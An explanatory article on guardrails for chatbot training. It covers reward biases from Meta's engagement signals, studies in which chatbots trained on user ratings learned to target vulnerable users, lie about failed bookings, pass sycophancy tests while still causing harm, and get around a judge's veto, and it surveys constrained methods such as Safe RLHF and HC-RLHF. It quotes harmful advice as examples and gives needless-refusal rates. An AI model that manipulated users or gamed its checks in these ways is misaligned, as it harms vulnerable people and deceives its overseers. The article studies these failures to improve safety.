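Meta also trained models to predict five things users might do after a reply: continue the chat within ten minutes, leave a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write a comment. The predictions for continuing and thumbs-up mostly agreed with the annotators' reward model about which versions were better. As with the heart predictions for Meta AI, that agreement didn't make them safe to train on, and the engineers found four biases.

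The predicted chance of a thumbs-up is higher for long answers than for clarifying questions, and it is also higher for the thanks, flattery and good wishes that come at the end of a chat. Both biases affect which reply scores highest when the chatbot writes several to the same message.

The third bias is that the ratio of positive to negative feedback differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image requests. A model can therefore predict feedback fairly well from the kind of conversation, without evaluating the reply. The fourth is that the prediction gives a reply credit for earlier turns. Someone who has enjoyed ten messages may like the eleventh regardless of its content.

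These last two biases should matter less in GRPO, which Meta eventually adopted. A bonus for the type of conversation or the user's good mood is the same for all replies to one message, so it cancels out when GRPO compares those replies. The bonus would still matter if a reply could change the apparent type of conversation, for instance by turning an ordinary chat flirtatious.

Meta used the predictions for continuing and thumbs-up only in rejection sampling. In this method, a model writes several replies to a prompt, a score ranks them, and the chatbot learns to imitate the best one if it is good enough. Rejection sampling optimizes the score less strongly than reinforcement learning does, because it can only select from replies that existing models write. But Meta repeats the selection for every version, so a slight bias toward farewells could still build up.

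### What Meta watched and what it enforced

Meta tracked many characteristics of the replies, but set firm limits on only a few things:

| Stage | Enforced |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data | At least 10% of samples from the first turn of a conversation, and at most 3% of conversations from any one character |
| Comparing replies | Limits on how much two replies could differ in length and number of emojis |
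| Reinforcement learning | A KL penalty and a penalty for very long replies |
| Release | Automated safety evaluation, attempts by testers to provoke unsafe behavior, and the win-rate ceiling |
| Live use | Automatic rejection of unsafe messages and replies |

The engineers monitored average length, lists, emojis, positive tone, preachiness, stock phrases, walls of text, needless refusals and broken character instructions. They also monitored scores on general tests of knowledge, math and coding, but the paper gives no level for any of these metrics that would stop a release. When one got worse, the team usually tried to correct it in the next version.

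This often worked. Needless refusals on user prompts fell from 48.8% in version 9 to 14.9% in version 14, then rose to 20.4% in version 15, which Meta released anyway. Scores on one coding test fell from 70% to 56% between versions 8 and 14. That loss may matter little for a chat character but would be serious in a general assistant.

The share of replies with a positive tone rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, which the paper counts as an improvement. But the rise could come from either kindness or flattery, and the main metrics don't test for sycophancy.

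An experiment with emojis shows that monitoring a characteristic, or even removing it from the reward, may not control it. Meta deleted all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so they could not affect the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied and amplified the style of earlier messages in the conversation. To prevent this, Meta began cleaning the training prompts as well, though it could also limit emojis in the replies directly.

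### What a week of engagement leaves out

Version 12 was a relatively easy failure to catch because people used it less. Meta's ceiling helps only when the reward model is wrong about what keeps people talking. A chatbot trained on an accurate reward model could still learn to keep lonely people talking for longer than is good for them, while breadth, depth and the win rate all looked healthy.

The paper says the product centers on entertainment, social connection and well-being, but it doesn't report any measure of well-being, or whether people came to depend on the characters, saw less of their friends or wished they had stopped sooner. In the study by OpenAI and MIT, the heaviest ChatGPT users had the worst outcomes on average. The cause is uncertain, but Meta's depth metric counts heavier use purely as success. Age limits would address only part of the problem. Robert Mahari of Stanford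 argued in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) that anyone experiencing loneliness may be vulnerable to an AI companion with no needs of its own.

Seven days is also too short to see most of these effects. It isn't long enough to distinguish lasting interest from novelty, which is a particular concern for features such as image generation. It also can't show whether someone who sends more messages this week will be satisfied in six months or will have deleted the app. If the eight weekly results compounded, breadth would have risen by about 21% and depth by about 74%. The paper doesn't report a long-term holdout group that could confirm this, and it acknowledges that model updates don't explain all of the growth in engagement.

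Meta released new versions three to six weeks apart, so it had time for longer tests. After a month, it could also have asked a random sample of users in each group whether they wished they had spent less time with the characters. If 20% of the control group said yes and Meta would accept a rise of at most two percentage points, it would need about 5,000 answers per group for a 5% error risk and 80% power. That is feasible for a product with millions of users.

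## Simulated users: harm to a minority that averages hide

A survey like this gives a company an average, which can look good while a few users come to serious harm. *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows how training on user feedback can cause this. In its experiments, chatbots trained on ratings from simulated users learned to give dangerous advice to the few users who would reward it, while treating everyone else well.

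### Four simulated settings

The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Williams and colleagues placed it in four settings where users might reward the wrong thing:

| Setting | What happens | What earns a high rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user feels drawn to something harmful, such as drugs or theft | Approval | To encourage it |
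| Booking | The user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool always fails | No mention of the failure | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user asks about trying something risky | Persuading the user to go ahead, because the simulated user then enjoys it | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | The user asks a political question | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

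Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 130,000 opening situations, so the chatbot never trained on the same one twice. A language model then played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The chatbot trained on both sets, and the next round began with the updated version. Training ended when the ratings stopped rising.

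Before training, the chatbot behaved well almost everywhere, with some lapses in the advice setting. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The chatbot told a chef who had given up heroin to take a small dose before a food critic's visit. It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of medication was unlikely to matter. Nobody had instructed it to give such advice, but some of its replies happened to be slightly more approving than others, and those received higher ratings.

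### Targeting 2% of users

In the first experiments, every user rewarded harmful replies. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rate an uncomfortable truth more highly. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Vulnerable users, whom the paper calls "gameable", gave high ratings when the chatbot approved of their harmful urges. The others preferred replies that helped them resist. The chatbot could read notes about each user, much as ChatGPT can with its memory feature. These notes described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

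When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot still learned to encourage their harmful urges while behaving well with the other 98%. One test used two versions of a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife. Both sent identical messages, but the notes described one as open to feedback and the other as easily led by the chatbot. The chatbot praised the open one for admitting the harm and offered to explore the causes. It told the easily led one to yell at his staff more often.

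Both kinds of simulated user also rated the finished therapy chatbots:

| Chatbot | Average rating from vulnerable users | Average rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Trained with 2% vulnerable users | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| Trained with only vulnerable users | 8.6 | 1.4 |

If 2% of a company's users are vulnerable, the chatbot in the middle row raises the average rating from 6.7 to 7.1. A breakdown by group would look even better, because vulnerable users' ratings rise the most. The company would easily catch the chatbot in the last row, since most users hate it. Training on a mixed population removes that warning sign, because it rewards the chatbot for keeping the other 98% happy.

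A smaller vulnerable group wouldn't necessarily be safer. The companion post *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* argues that the number of examples from vulnerable users probably matters more than their share. If a company collects a million ratings, 2% of them is 20,000. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found a similar effect with malicious users, who needed only a little feedback to spread false information through a model's answers.

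To test whether the notes about gullible users had made the chatbot's task too easy, Williams and colleagues tried other clues, with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target gullible users. In another version, there were no notes and both groups began with the same messages, so the chatbot had to judge from the user's next reply. It made more mistakes, but it still behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

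### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues ran their trained chatbots through two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, all scored so that lower is better. The first sycophancy test measures how much a chatbot's accuracy shifts when the user suggests an answer. The second measures how much its feedback on a piece of work changes when the user claims to have written it, or to like or dislike it. In the toxicity test, the chatbot completes each sentence in a set 25 times, and the score is the share of sentences with at least one toxic completion.

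| Chatbot | Suggested answers | Feedback on work | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, only vulnerable users | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% vulnerable users | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored about as well as the original. The test questions had no notes marking the user as vulnerable, so they never triggered the harmful behavior. The chatbot would have passed a launch gate based on these tests.

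The last row is more troubling. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, and in some runs these made up as much as 75% of it. The examples hardly reduced the harmful therapy advice, but they produced the best scores in the table because they taught the chatbot to do well on questions like those in the tests.

A reader of the companion post asked whether a company could run such tests with each user's notes included. The researchers replied that these tests would be cheap enough to run regularly but would probably catch only some of the harm.

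### A judge with a veto

The more promising remedy used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the thumbs-up examples. The researchers tried a general question about harm, a list of principles and a five-point scale. They also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version solved the problem, and the benefits of the better versions didn't add up when they were combined.

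In therapy and political conversations, the judge recognized most of the harmful replies, yet the chatbot still learned to produce them. Among the examples that passed the judge's filter, mildly approving replies had better ratings than neutral ones, and the chatbot learned to be more approving than any example left in its training data. By the end of training, the judge was rejecting almost all of the therapy conversations.

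That rising rejection rate would be a useful guardrail. The filtered data alone would show a company mostly harmless examples, but if it also tracked rejections, it could stop training when they began to rise. It could also use the judge to block replies before users see them, which would have stopped most of the harmful ones in these two settings.

In the booking setting, the judge could see that the tool had failed, and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception, so it stopped the chatbot from claiming that bookings had succeeded. The chatbot then learned to discourage people from booking at all. When someone wanted a pass for an international film festival, it warned that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* compares this to whack-a-mole, because removing one form of manipulation leaves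 the reward for manipulation in place.

### How training gets around a constraint

The veto works as a training constraint, and its failure in the booking setting doesn't require the chatbot to know that a judge exists. An invented example shows why. Before training, a chatbot reports a failed booking 98% of the time, lies about it 1% of the time and discourages the user from booking 1% of the time. Users' ratings give lying a score 6 points higher than honesty, and discouraging a score 5 points higher. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta=1$, the formula from the first section gives:

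| Training | Reports the failure | Lies | Discourages the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 15% | 62% | 23% |
| No lies allowed | 40% | 0% | 60% |

The constraint eliminates lies, but discouragement rises from 23% to 60% of replies. The constraint is still worth having, because total harm falls from 85% to 60%. However, a dashboard that counted only lies would show no harm, and discouragement is harder to notice than lies. Increasing the Lagrange multiplier on lies wouldn't help, because there are none left to penalize.

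The company could add a constraint on discouragement, but training would then favor whichever profitable behavior the new measure missed. It would do better to remove the reward for deception, in this case by collecting the rating after the user has found out whether the ticket exists. That works for bookings, where users soon learn the truth, but not when a user remains grateful for bad advice.

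### Limits for groups and for the worst-off

Suppose a company measures well-being on a scale of 0 to 100 at the start and end of a month, and a new chatbot lowers the scores of 2% of its users by 30 points each. If the other users' scores don't change, the average falls by 0.6 points, which is within a non-inferiority margin of one point. If the other 98% gain one point each, the average rises by about 0.4.

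The company could instead set a limit for vulnerable users or for whichever users did worst. The table assumes that each person's score also varies by chance, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. The sample sizes give 80% power with a 5% error risk.

| Guardrail | Largest loss allowed | Effect if 2% lose 30 points | Effect if 2% lose 10 points | Users per version |
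|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all users | 1 point | −0.6, passes | −0.2, passes | 1,200 |
| Average of vulnerable users | 5 points | −30, fails | −10, fails | 2,500, including 50 vulnerable |
| Average of the worst 2% of changes | 5 points | −9, fails | −0.6, passes | 600 |

A limit for each group $g$ has the same form as the constraint in the first section, with the average taken over that group alone:

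$$J_g(\pi)\ge J_g(\pi_0)-m_g\quad\text{for every group } g$$

This is the most reliable option if the company knows who is vulnerable. Otherwise it has to use a broader group, such as people who ask for emotional support, and the harmless conversations dilute the loss. If one in five people in that group is vulnerable and loses 30 points, the group's average falls by 6 points and just fails the limit. If one in ten is vulnerable, the average falls by 3 points and passes. Dividing users by age would not help if 2% of every age group were vulnerable.

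The company could check many groups, but each one gives a harmless chatbot another chance to fail, as with Spotify's guardrails. With twenty groups, it would need about 130 people from each instead of 50 to keep 80% power for the whole decision.

A limit on the worst-off share doesn't require a list of groups. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome among the worst-off share $\alpha$. *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback* (2023) defines it as

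$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(X)=\sup_{x}\Big\{x-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(x-X)^{+}\big]\Big\}$$

Here $X$ is a person's outcome and $(x-X)^{+}$ is the amount by which it falls short of $x$, or zero if it doesn't. The best $x$ is the cutoff between the worst-off share and everyone else. With $\alpha=1$, the formula gives the ordinary average. As $\alpha$ shrinks, it approaches the single worst outcome. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022) warns that training for the worst case can make a policy too cautious, so the paper limits CVaR instead.

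CVaR detects severe harm better than moderate harm. Some people have a bad month whichever chatbot they use, so in the example the worst 2% of changes average −24 points even with the old version. If the new version lowers vulnerable users' scores by 30 points, many of them fall into the worst 2%, and that group's average drops to −33. If it lowers them by only 10 points, few users fall that far and the average barely moves. Real scores probably include more extreme changes than a normal distribution does, in which case the company would need more than 600 users.

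Both limits also depend on harmed users answering the survey, and these users may have stopped using the chatbot or may not want to answer. When the measure covers only 2% of users, a few missing people make a large difference. A monthly survey is also too slow to guide each training step. A model could predict the survey results instead, but the chatbot could learn to get around it, just as it did with the judge.

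### Reading conversations when the group is unknown

People can also review a random sample of conversations. If 2% contain a harmful reply, a reviewer who reads 150 has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But if harmful replies appear only in 2% of conversations about addiction, and one conversation in a hundred is about addiction, the reviewer must read about 15,000 to have the same chance. Sampling more heavily from sensitive topics reduces the work, but only if the company has identified the right topics.

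The reviewer also has to recognize the harm, which may depend on who the user is. The model that Williams and colleagues used to measure harm often didn't rate encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful unless its input showed that the user was gullible. A reviewer therefore needs the same notes about the user that the chatbot had. Even then, a bad reply may look like an isolated mistake. A better test is to send the chatbot the same message twice and change only the notes about the user, as with the two restaurant owners.

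*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to study sales pressure. Each simulated customer asked a company's chatbot for advice and revealed either a weakness, such as having little money, or its opposite. Detectors trained on the results were 79% accurate at recognizing replies that exploited the customer's situation. Other language models without this training averaged at most 62%.

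Even a detector that is 79% accurate gives reviewers many false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose it scans 10,000 conversations, of which 200 are harmful, and is equally accurate on harmful and harmless ones. It would flag about 2,200, of which only about 7% would be harmful. Reviewers who read only the flagged conversations would find harm more than three times as often as in a random sample, but they would miss about 40 of the 200 harmful ones.

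The detectors were also less accurate on weaknesses missing from their training data. A company would have the same difficulty with a group like the red-loving users, since nobody would think to look for them. The chatbot's written reasoning might help identify such users. When asked whether a company could train a model to identify vulnerable users and exclude their ratings, Carroll noted that the trained chatbot sometimes named the relevant traits in its reasoning before a reply. But that reasoning mostly presented the harmful advice as good for the user, so a reviewer couldn't accept it without checking.

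### Real users and newer models

Williams and colleagues simulated their users. In reality, booking tools don't always fail, and people who try something risky don't always enjoy it. The researchers accept this and say they wanted to show what could happen, not how often it does. Their argument holds if even a small share of real users reward harmful replies. Users might do so because they like agreement, because they rate an answer before its consequences appear, or because they can't see what the chatbot has done. OpenAI's April 2025 update makes the first two reasons easy to believe.

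The small model is less of a problem, because the researchers repeated the training with three Gemma 2 models from Google, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and harmful behavior rose significantly in those too. All of these models are now old, but newer ones are better at picking up clues about a user, which would make targeting easier.

Jiang and colleagues tested 15 models, including several from 2026, by secretly instructing them to promote the option they had not recommended on their own. Fourteen did so, while GPT-6.1-sol promoted the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies. Twelve models used the customer's distress or lack of money as an argument. In one case, an airline's customer said money was very tight and asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher, and the chatbot cited this lack of money as a reason to take the voucher. Across the nine open models, customers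 who said they were short of money met this kind of pressure more often than those who said they weren't, and the instruction widened the gap by 10.4 percentage points.

These models were following instructions, so the study shows that they can exploit a weakness but not that training on ratings would teach them to. Jiang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advised real people while pursuing a hidden goal. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful, so training on those ratings would have rewarded the manipulation.

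A guardrail on manipulation could count manipulative tactics or measure their effect on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) did both in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of 10,101 participants which found that a model's tendency to manipulate doesn't reliably predict its success. A model that manipulates rarely but very effectively could therefore stay within a limit on the number of manipulative replies.

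Results from one setting may not carry over to another either. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding ranked six leading models by how often they manipulated in each of six settings, from negotiations to tasks carried out by AI agents. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, close to zero. A company that finds its chatbot honest in sales conversations would still have to test it in conversations with people seeking emotional support.

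## Language models trained under a safety constraint and then tested on held-out data

A company can keep some prompts out of a chatbot's training and use them to check whether the finished model stays within a limit. Several research groups have combined this check with constrained training, using the same guardrail to train the model and then to decide whether to release it. They have mostly done this for harmful answers, which people can label before any user sees them.

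### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) collects separate judgments of helpfulness and safety from annotators. With ordinary preference data, annotators pick the better answer overall, so they must weigh the two qualities against each other when they conflict. For example, if someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% on a single overall preference.

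The helpfulness choices train a reward model $R$, and the safety choices train a cost model $C$. Annotators also label each answer safe or harmful, and the cost model learns to score harmful answers above zero and safe ones below.

Ideally, no answer would have a cost above zero. But training would then have to control every answer the model could possibly give, which *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) also describes as too hard. Safe RLHF limits the average cost instead:

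$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d\le 0$$

The number $d$ sets how strict the limit is. With $d=1$, the average cost must be −1 or lower. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit, as in the first section.

Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small model. From the second round on, they added prompts that had led to harmful answers. The share of answers to their test prompts that people labeled harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.45%, and people also found the answers more helpful.

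The Safe RLHF paper also tested seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the middle weights did worse than Safe RLHF. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value leads to the same best policy, so the multiplier's main advantage is that it can find this weight in a single run.

### High-Confidence Safe RLHF

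A model's average cost may be below the limit during training partly by luck, and may exceed it on new prompts. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) introduced HC-RLHF, which adds a final test that limits the chance of accepting an unsafe model.

It first splits the prompts at random into a training set and a held-out set. It then trains the model for helpfulness under a deliberately pessimistic limit:

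$$\bar C+K\,s\le\tau,\qquad K=4\,\frac{t_{B}}{\sqrt{B}}+2\,\frac{t_{n}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar C$ is the average cost, $s$ the standard deviation of the costs and $\tau$ the limit. $B$ is the number of prompts in each training step and $n$ the number of held-out prompts. The values $t_B$ and $t_n$ come from Student's t-distribution and are close to 1.645 for a 5% risk and large samples. The extra term $Ks$ makes the finished model more likely to pass the test.

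When training ends, the model answers the held-out prompts and the cost model scores the answers. HC-RLHF calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost:

$$U=\bar C_{\text{held-out}}+t_{n}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If $U\le\tau$, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

In this invented example, the limit is 0, the accepted risk is 5% and the costs have a standard deviation of 3.

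| Held-out prompts | Average cost | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.15 | +0.01 | No solution found |
| 4,000 | −0.15 | −0.07 | Model returned |
| 1,000 | −0.25 | −0.09 | Model returned |

The first model may well be safe, but 1,000 prompts are too few to establish that with enough confidence. More prompts or a lower average cost would let it pass.

The guarantee follows from the upper bound. HC-RLHF can return an unsafe model only if the true average cost is above $\tau$ and the calculated bound is below it. The bound falls below the true average cost at most 5% of the time, however the model was trained, because training never used the held-out prompts.

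*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) proposed the option of returning nothing and going back to the existing system when the data can't support a new one. An algorithm that always returned nothing would satisfy the guarantee, so a company also has to check how often the method produces a usable model. HC-RLHF counts "no solution found" as safe, which is true only if the existing system is safe. For example, when OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update, it went back to a version that was also sycophantic.

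### A non-inferiority test with a fixed limit

Like Spotify's non-inferiority test, the held-out test requires evidence of safety, not just a lack of evidence of harm. Spotify's margin is relative to the current version, but HC-RLHF's limit is a fixed number, so that number needs a clear meaning. In Safe RLHF, zero separates safe answers from harmful ones because the cost model learns from labels. HC-RLHF's cost model learns only from comparisons, so its zero point is as arbitrary as that of Meta's helpfulness score.

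*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) points out that a limit relative to a baseline avoids this problem. A company could have the old and new models answer the same held-out prompts and calculate the upper bound on the average increase in cost. If that bound is below the margin, the new model passes an ordinary non-inferiority test.

### Results on three models

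Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B with HC-RLHF. The cost model rated at least 97% of each model's answers safe. GPT-4 compared the Llama version with one trained by Safe RLHF on 100 new prompts. It rated the HC-RLHF answer more helpful on 55 prompts and less helpful on 30. It rated the same model's answer less harmful on 46 prompts and more harmful on 29.

To check the guarantee, they ran the method 30 times on the smallest model with an accepted risk of 10%. Every model passed the held-out test, and none was unsafe on a larger set of prompts. Zero failures in 30 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, so the result fits the guarantee. But no run produced an unsafe model for the test to reject, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well the test catches them.

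The pessimistic limit probably explains why every model passed. In the invented example, with 64 prompts in each training step, the formula would push the average cost down to about −2.8 during training, although a held-out average of −0.16 would be enough to pass. Part of HC-RLHF's advantage over Safe RLHF may come from this much stricter training target. A comparison that gave Safe RLHF an equally strict target would show how much.

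In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama once with each method at each of five limits. Both methods met the limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12.

### What the guarantee doesn't cover

The test measures the cost model's scores, so it can't detect harm that the cost model misses. The Safe RLHF cost models classified between 85% and 96% of test answers correctly, and training may make a policy produce more of the kinds of answer they misclassify. Suppose the measured average cost is −0.25, but 10% of the answers contain subtle harm that the cost model scores 4 points too low. The true average is then +0.15, which is over the limit. Adding held-out prompts would make the company more confident in the measured average without correcting the error.

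People can check for this by labeling a random sample of held-out answers. If they find no harmful answers in a sample of about 300, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are harmful, provided the labels are right.

The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the held-out set. Suppose the average cost is +3 on risky prompts and −0.42 on all others. If 5% of prompts are risky, the overall average is −0.25 and the model is within the limit. If that share rises to 15%, the average becomes +0.09 and the same model exceeds the limit. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection and that rare requests may become common.

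Finally, the guarantee covers only one attempt. If a model fails, the engineers will probably change something, retrain and test on the same held-out prompts. With enough attempts, an unsafe model may pass by luck, as with the twenty variants in the Spotify section. If the engineers also study which prompts caused the failure, they can fit the next model to those prompts, and the held-out set gradually becomes training data.

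A company that plans up to five attempts can divide the 5% risk and test each model at 1%. This is valid as long as the engineers learn only that a model failed, not by how much or on which prompts. In the example with 1,000 prompts, the average cost would then have to be below about −0.22 instead of −0.16.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers an algorithm, Thresholdout, for engineers who need more feedback. It compares each result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it reveals only the training result. If they differ, it reveals the held-out result with random noise added and uses up part of a fixed budget. Once the budget is gone, the company needs new held-out prompts.

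### Multipliers that oscillate

A held-out test can reject a model that broke its limit, but it would be more efficient to avoid training one. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes much of the oscillation mentioned in the first section to delay. By the time the multiplier is large enough, the policy may already be improving, so the penalty pushes it further than necessary. The paper adds a penalty on the square of the violation, which acts immediately. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead makes the multiplier also depend on the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing.

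Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that the usual theory guarantees a good result only for the average of all the policies during training. The final policy may be far from that average and exceed the limit, which matters because a company releases the final model.

Their method predicts where the constraint is heading. If $g_t$ is the room above the limit in round $t$, the multiplier responds to

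$$2g_t-g_{t-1}$$

This extends the latest change by one more round. In the first section's example, accuracy was 3 points below its floor after round 1 and 1 point below after round 2, so the ordinary update raised the multiplier from 1.5 to 2.0. The prediction for the next round is $2(-1)-(-3)=+1$, a point above the floor, so the new update would instead lower it from 1.5 to 1.0.

Li and colleagues proved that this version converges to or near the best policy, assuming, among other things, that some policy meets every limit by some margin. They then trained Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF's published reward and cost models, using step sizes large enough to make ordinary training unstable. Their method ended within the safety limit and scored higher than ordinary training on both helpfulness and safety. The advantage might be smaller with smaller steps.

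Prediction also amplifies noise. If the random errors in two successive measurements are independent, the variance of $2g_t-g_{t-1}$ is five times that of a single measurement. The extra noise matters little when a cost model scores thousands of answers per round, but it would be a serious problem for a noisy measure such as retention.

### Constrained GRPO

A multiplier can also rise without having much effect. As the first section explained, this happens in GRPO when engineers combine the reward and penalties before rescaling them. Girgis and colleagues fixed this by rescaling each signal separately, and they tested the fix on a driving model that had to obey three rules in 99% of scenes. When they combined the signals first, the multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but the model still missed the target. With separate rescaling, the model responded quickly.

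The result on difficult test scenes shows why a held-out check is still necessary:

| Rule | Before this training | Constrained GRPO | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 95.3% | 95.7% | 99% |
| Stays on the drivable area | 78.9% | 92.8% | 99% |
| Correct driving direction | 97.8% | 98.9% | 99% |

The model improved on all three rules and had the best overall score of the trained models. However, it would have failed a held-out test that required 99% compliance. In simulated follow-up scenes, where it had to recover from less familiar positions, it followed the rules only 83% to 90% of the time.

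Girgis and colleagues also trained models on school math problems, with short answers as the goal and correctness as a constraint. Correctness is what users care about most here, and brevity is a convenience. The largest model got 88.7% of the problems right, using an average of 257 tokens (words or parts of words). The weighted-sum method from Liu and colleagues produced answers half as long but got only 76.8% right. An older constrained method that trains a critic got 89.1% right with 328 tokens.

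### Limits that no model can meet

Sometimes the limits conflict. Suppose a company allows at most 1% harmful answers and at most 5% needless refusals, but the best model it can train gives 2% harmful answers when it refuses 5% of acceptable requests, and has to refuse 9% to reduce harmful answers to 1%. Both multipliers then keep rising, and the success metric has less and less influence on training.

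Latham and Moharrami show how to check for this problem before the main training. If there is one guardrail, the company can train for it alone and see whether the limit can be met. If there are several, the company has to find a single policy that meets all the limits with some margin, because limits that separate policies can meet individually may be impossible to meet together.

Such a policy also sets a ceiling on the multiplier. If the policy scores $L$ points below the best unconstrained policy and clears the limit by $\rho$ points, the multiplier never needs to exceed $L/\rho$. For example, if a cautious chatbot loses 10 points of thumbs-up and clears its accuracy floor by 2 points, a multiplier that stays above 5 is a sign that something in the training isn't working.

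Latham and Moharrami's own method uses a fixed set of comparisons from two groups, such as a product's main users and a protected minority. It maximizes the first group's reward while keeping the second group's average reward above a floor. The formula in the first section gives the best policy for any multiplier, so the method only has to search for the right multiplier.

A cautious version raises the floor by the largest plausible error in the protected group's reward model. It either returns a policy that meets the original floor with high probability or reports that it can't certify one. Unlike HC-RLHF, it accounts for errors caused by limited preference data. But the guarantee depends on the reward model having the right mathematical form, and more data won't correct the error if the form is wrong.

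The experiment was much simpler than training a chatbot because the policy only had to choose between two existing answers to each of about 74,000 prompts. The goal was to improve safety while keeping helpfulness above a floor, set at 70% of the possible improvement. The average helpfulness score rose from −0.887 to −0.648, almost exactly the floor of −0.647, and the policy met the floor on about 7,000 test prompts. The safety score also improved. Latham and Moharrami didn't use the cautious version here, so the experiment doesn't test its guarantee.

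### Limits met only on average

An average can hide a few extremely harmful answers, as it hid the vulnerable users in the previous section. If 95 answers have a cost of −1 and five have a cost of +15, the average is −0.2, which satisfies a limit of zero. Counting violations, as Constrained GRPO does, would show that 5% of the answers are harmful, but it would count a rude remark the same as instructions for poisoning someone.

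The RAD method in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole range of a model's harm scores with that of a reference model. It sorts each model's scores from lowest to highest, compares them at each position and rewards improvements. It can give more weight to the most harmful answers, for example by using the CVaR measure from the previous section.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B this way. The cost model rated 97% of the CVaR version's answers as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 92% for the version that weighted all positions equally. GPT-4o-mini then compared the models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training. It judged the CVaR version less harmful 29% of the time, more harmful 25% of the time, and tied otherwise. This advantage is small, and some of the versions that put extra weight on severe harm were less helpful.

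The constraint adds up the improvements but doesn't subtract the losses at positions where the new model is worse. With equal weights, a model could meet the limit by making mild answers milder while its worst answers got worse. Chittepu and colleagues say these losses typically approach zero by the end of training, but a company should check this on held-out data.

### From labeled costs to live guardrails

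All these methods rely on a cost that a model can assign to an answer without showing it to a user. Retention and complaints can be measured only after people have used the chatbot. To use them in HC-RLHF, a company would have to replace the held-out prompts with a held-out group of users, which would make the final step an A/B test. It would also have to calculate the standard error over users, not messages.

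The limit should then be relative to the current model. Retention changes with holidays and competitors' launches, so a fixed limit could reject a good model or pass a bad one depending on when it was tested. Comparing the new model with the current one over the same period would reduce this problem, because both groups of users would go through the same events.

Measuring rare outcomes requires large tests. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 leads to a complaint and the company will accept a 10% relative increase. With a 5% error risk and 80% power, it needs about 1.2 million conversations per version, even if they are all independent. It should also check retention, because complaints fall when dissatisfied users leave.

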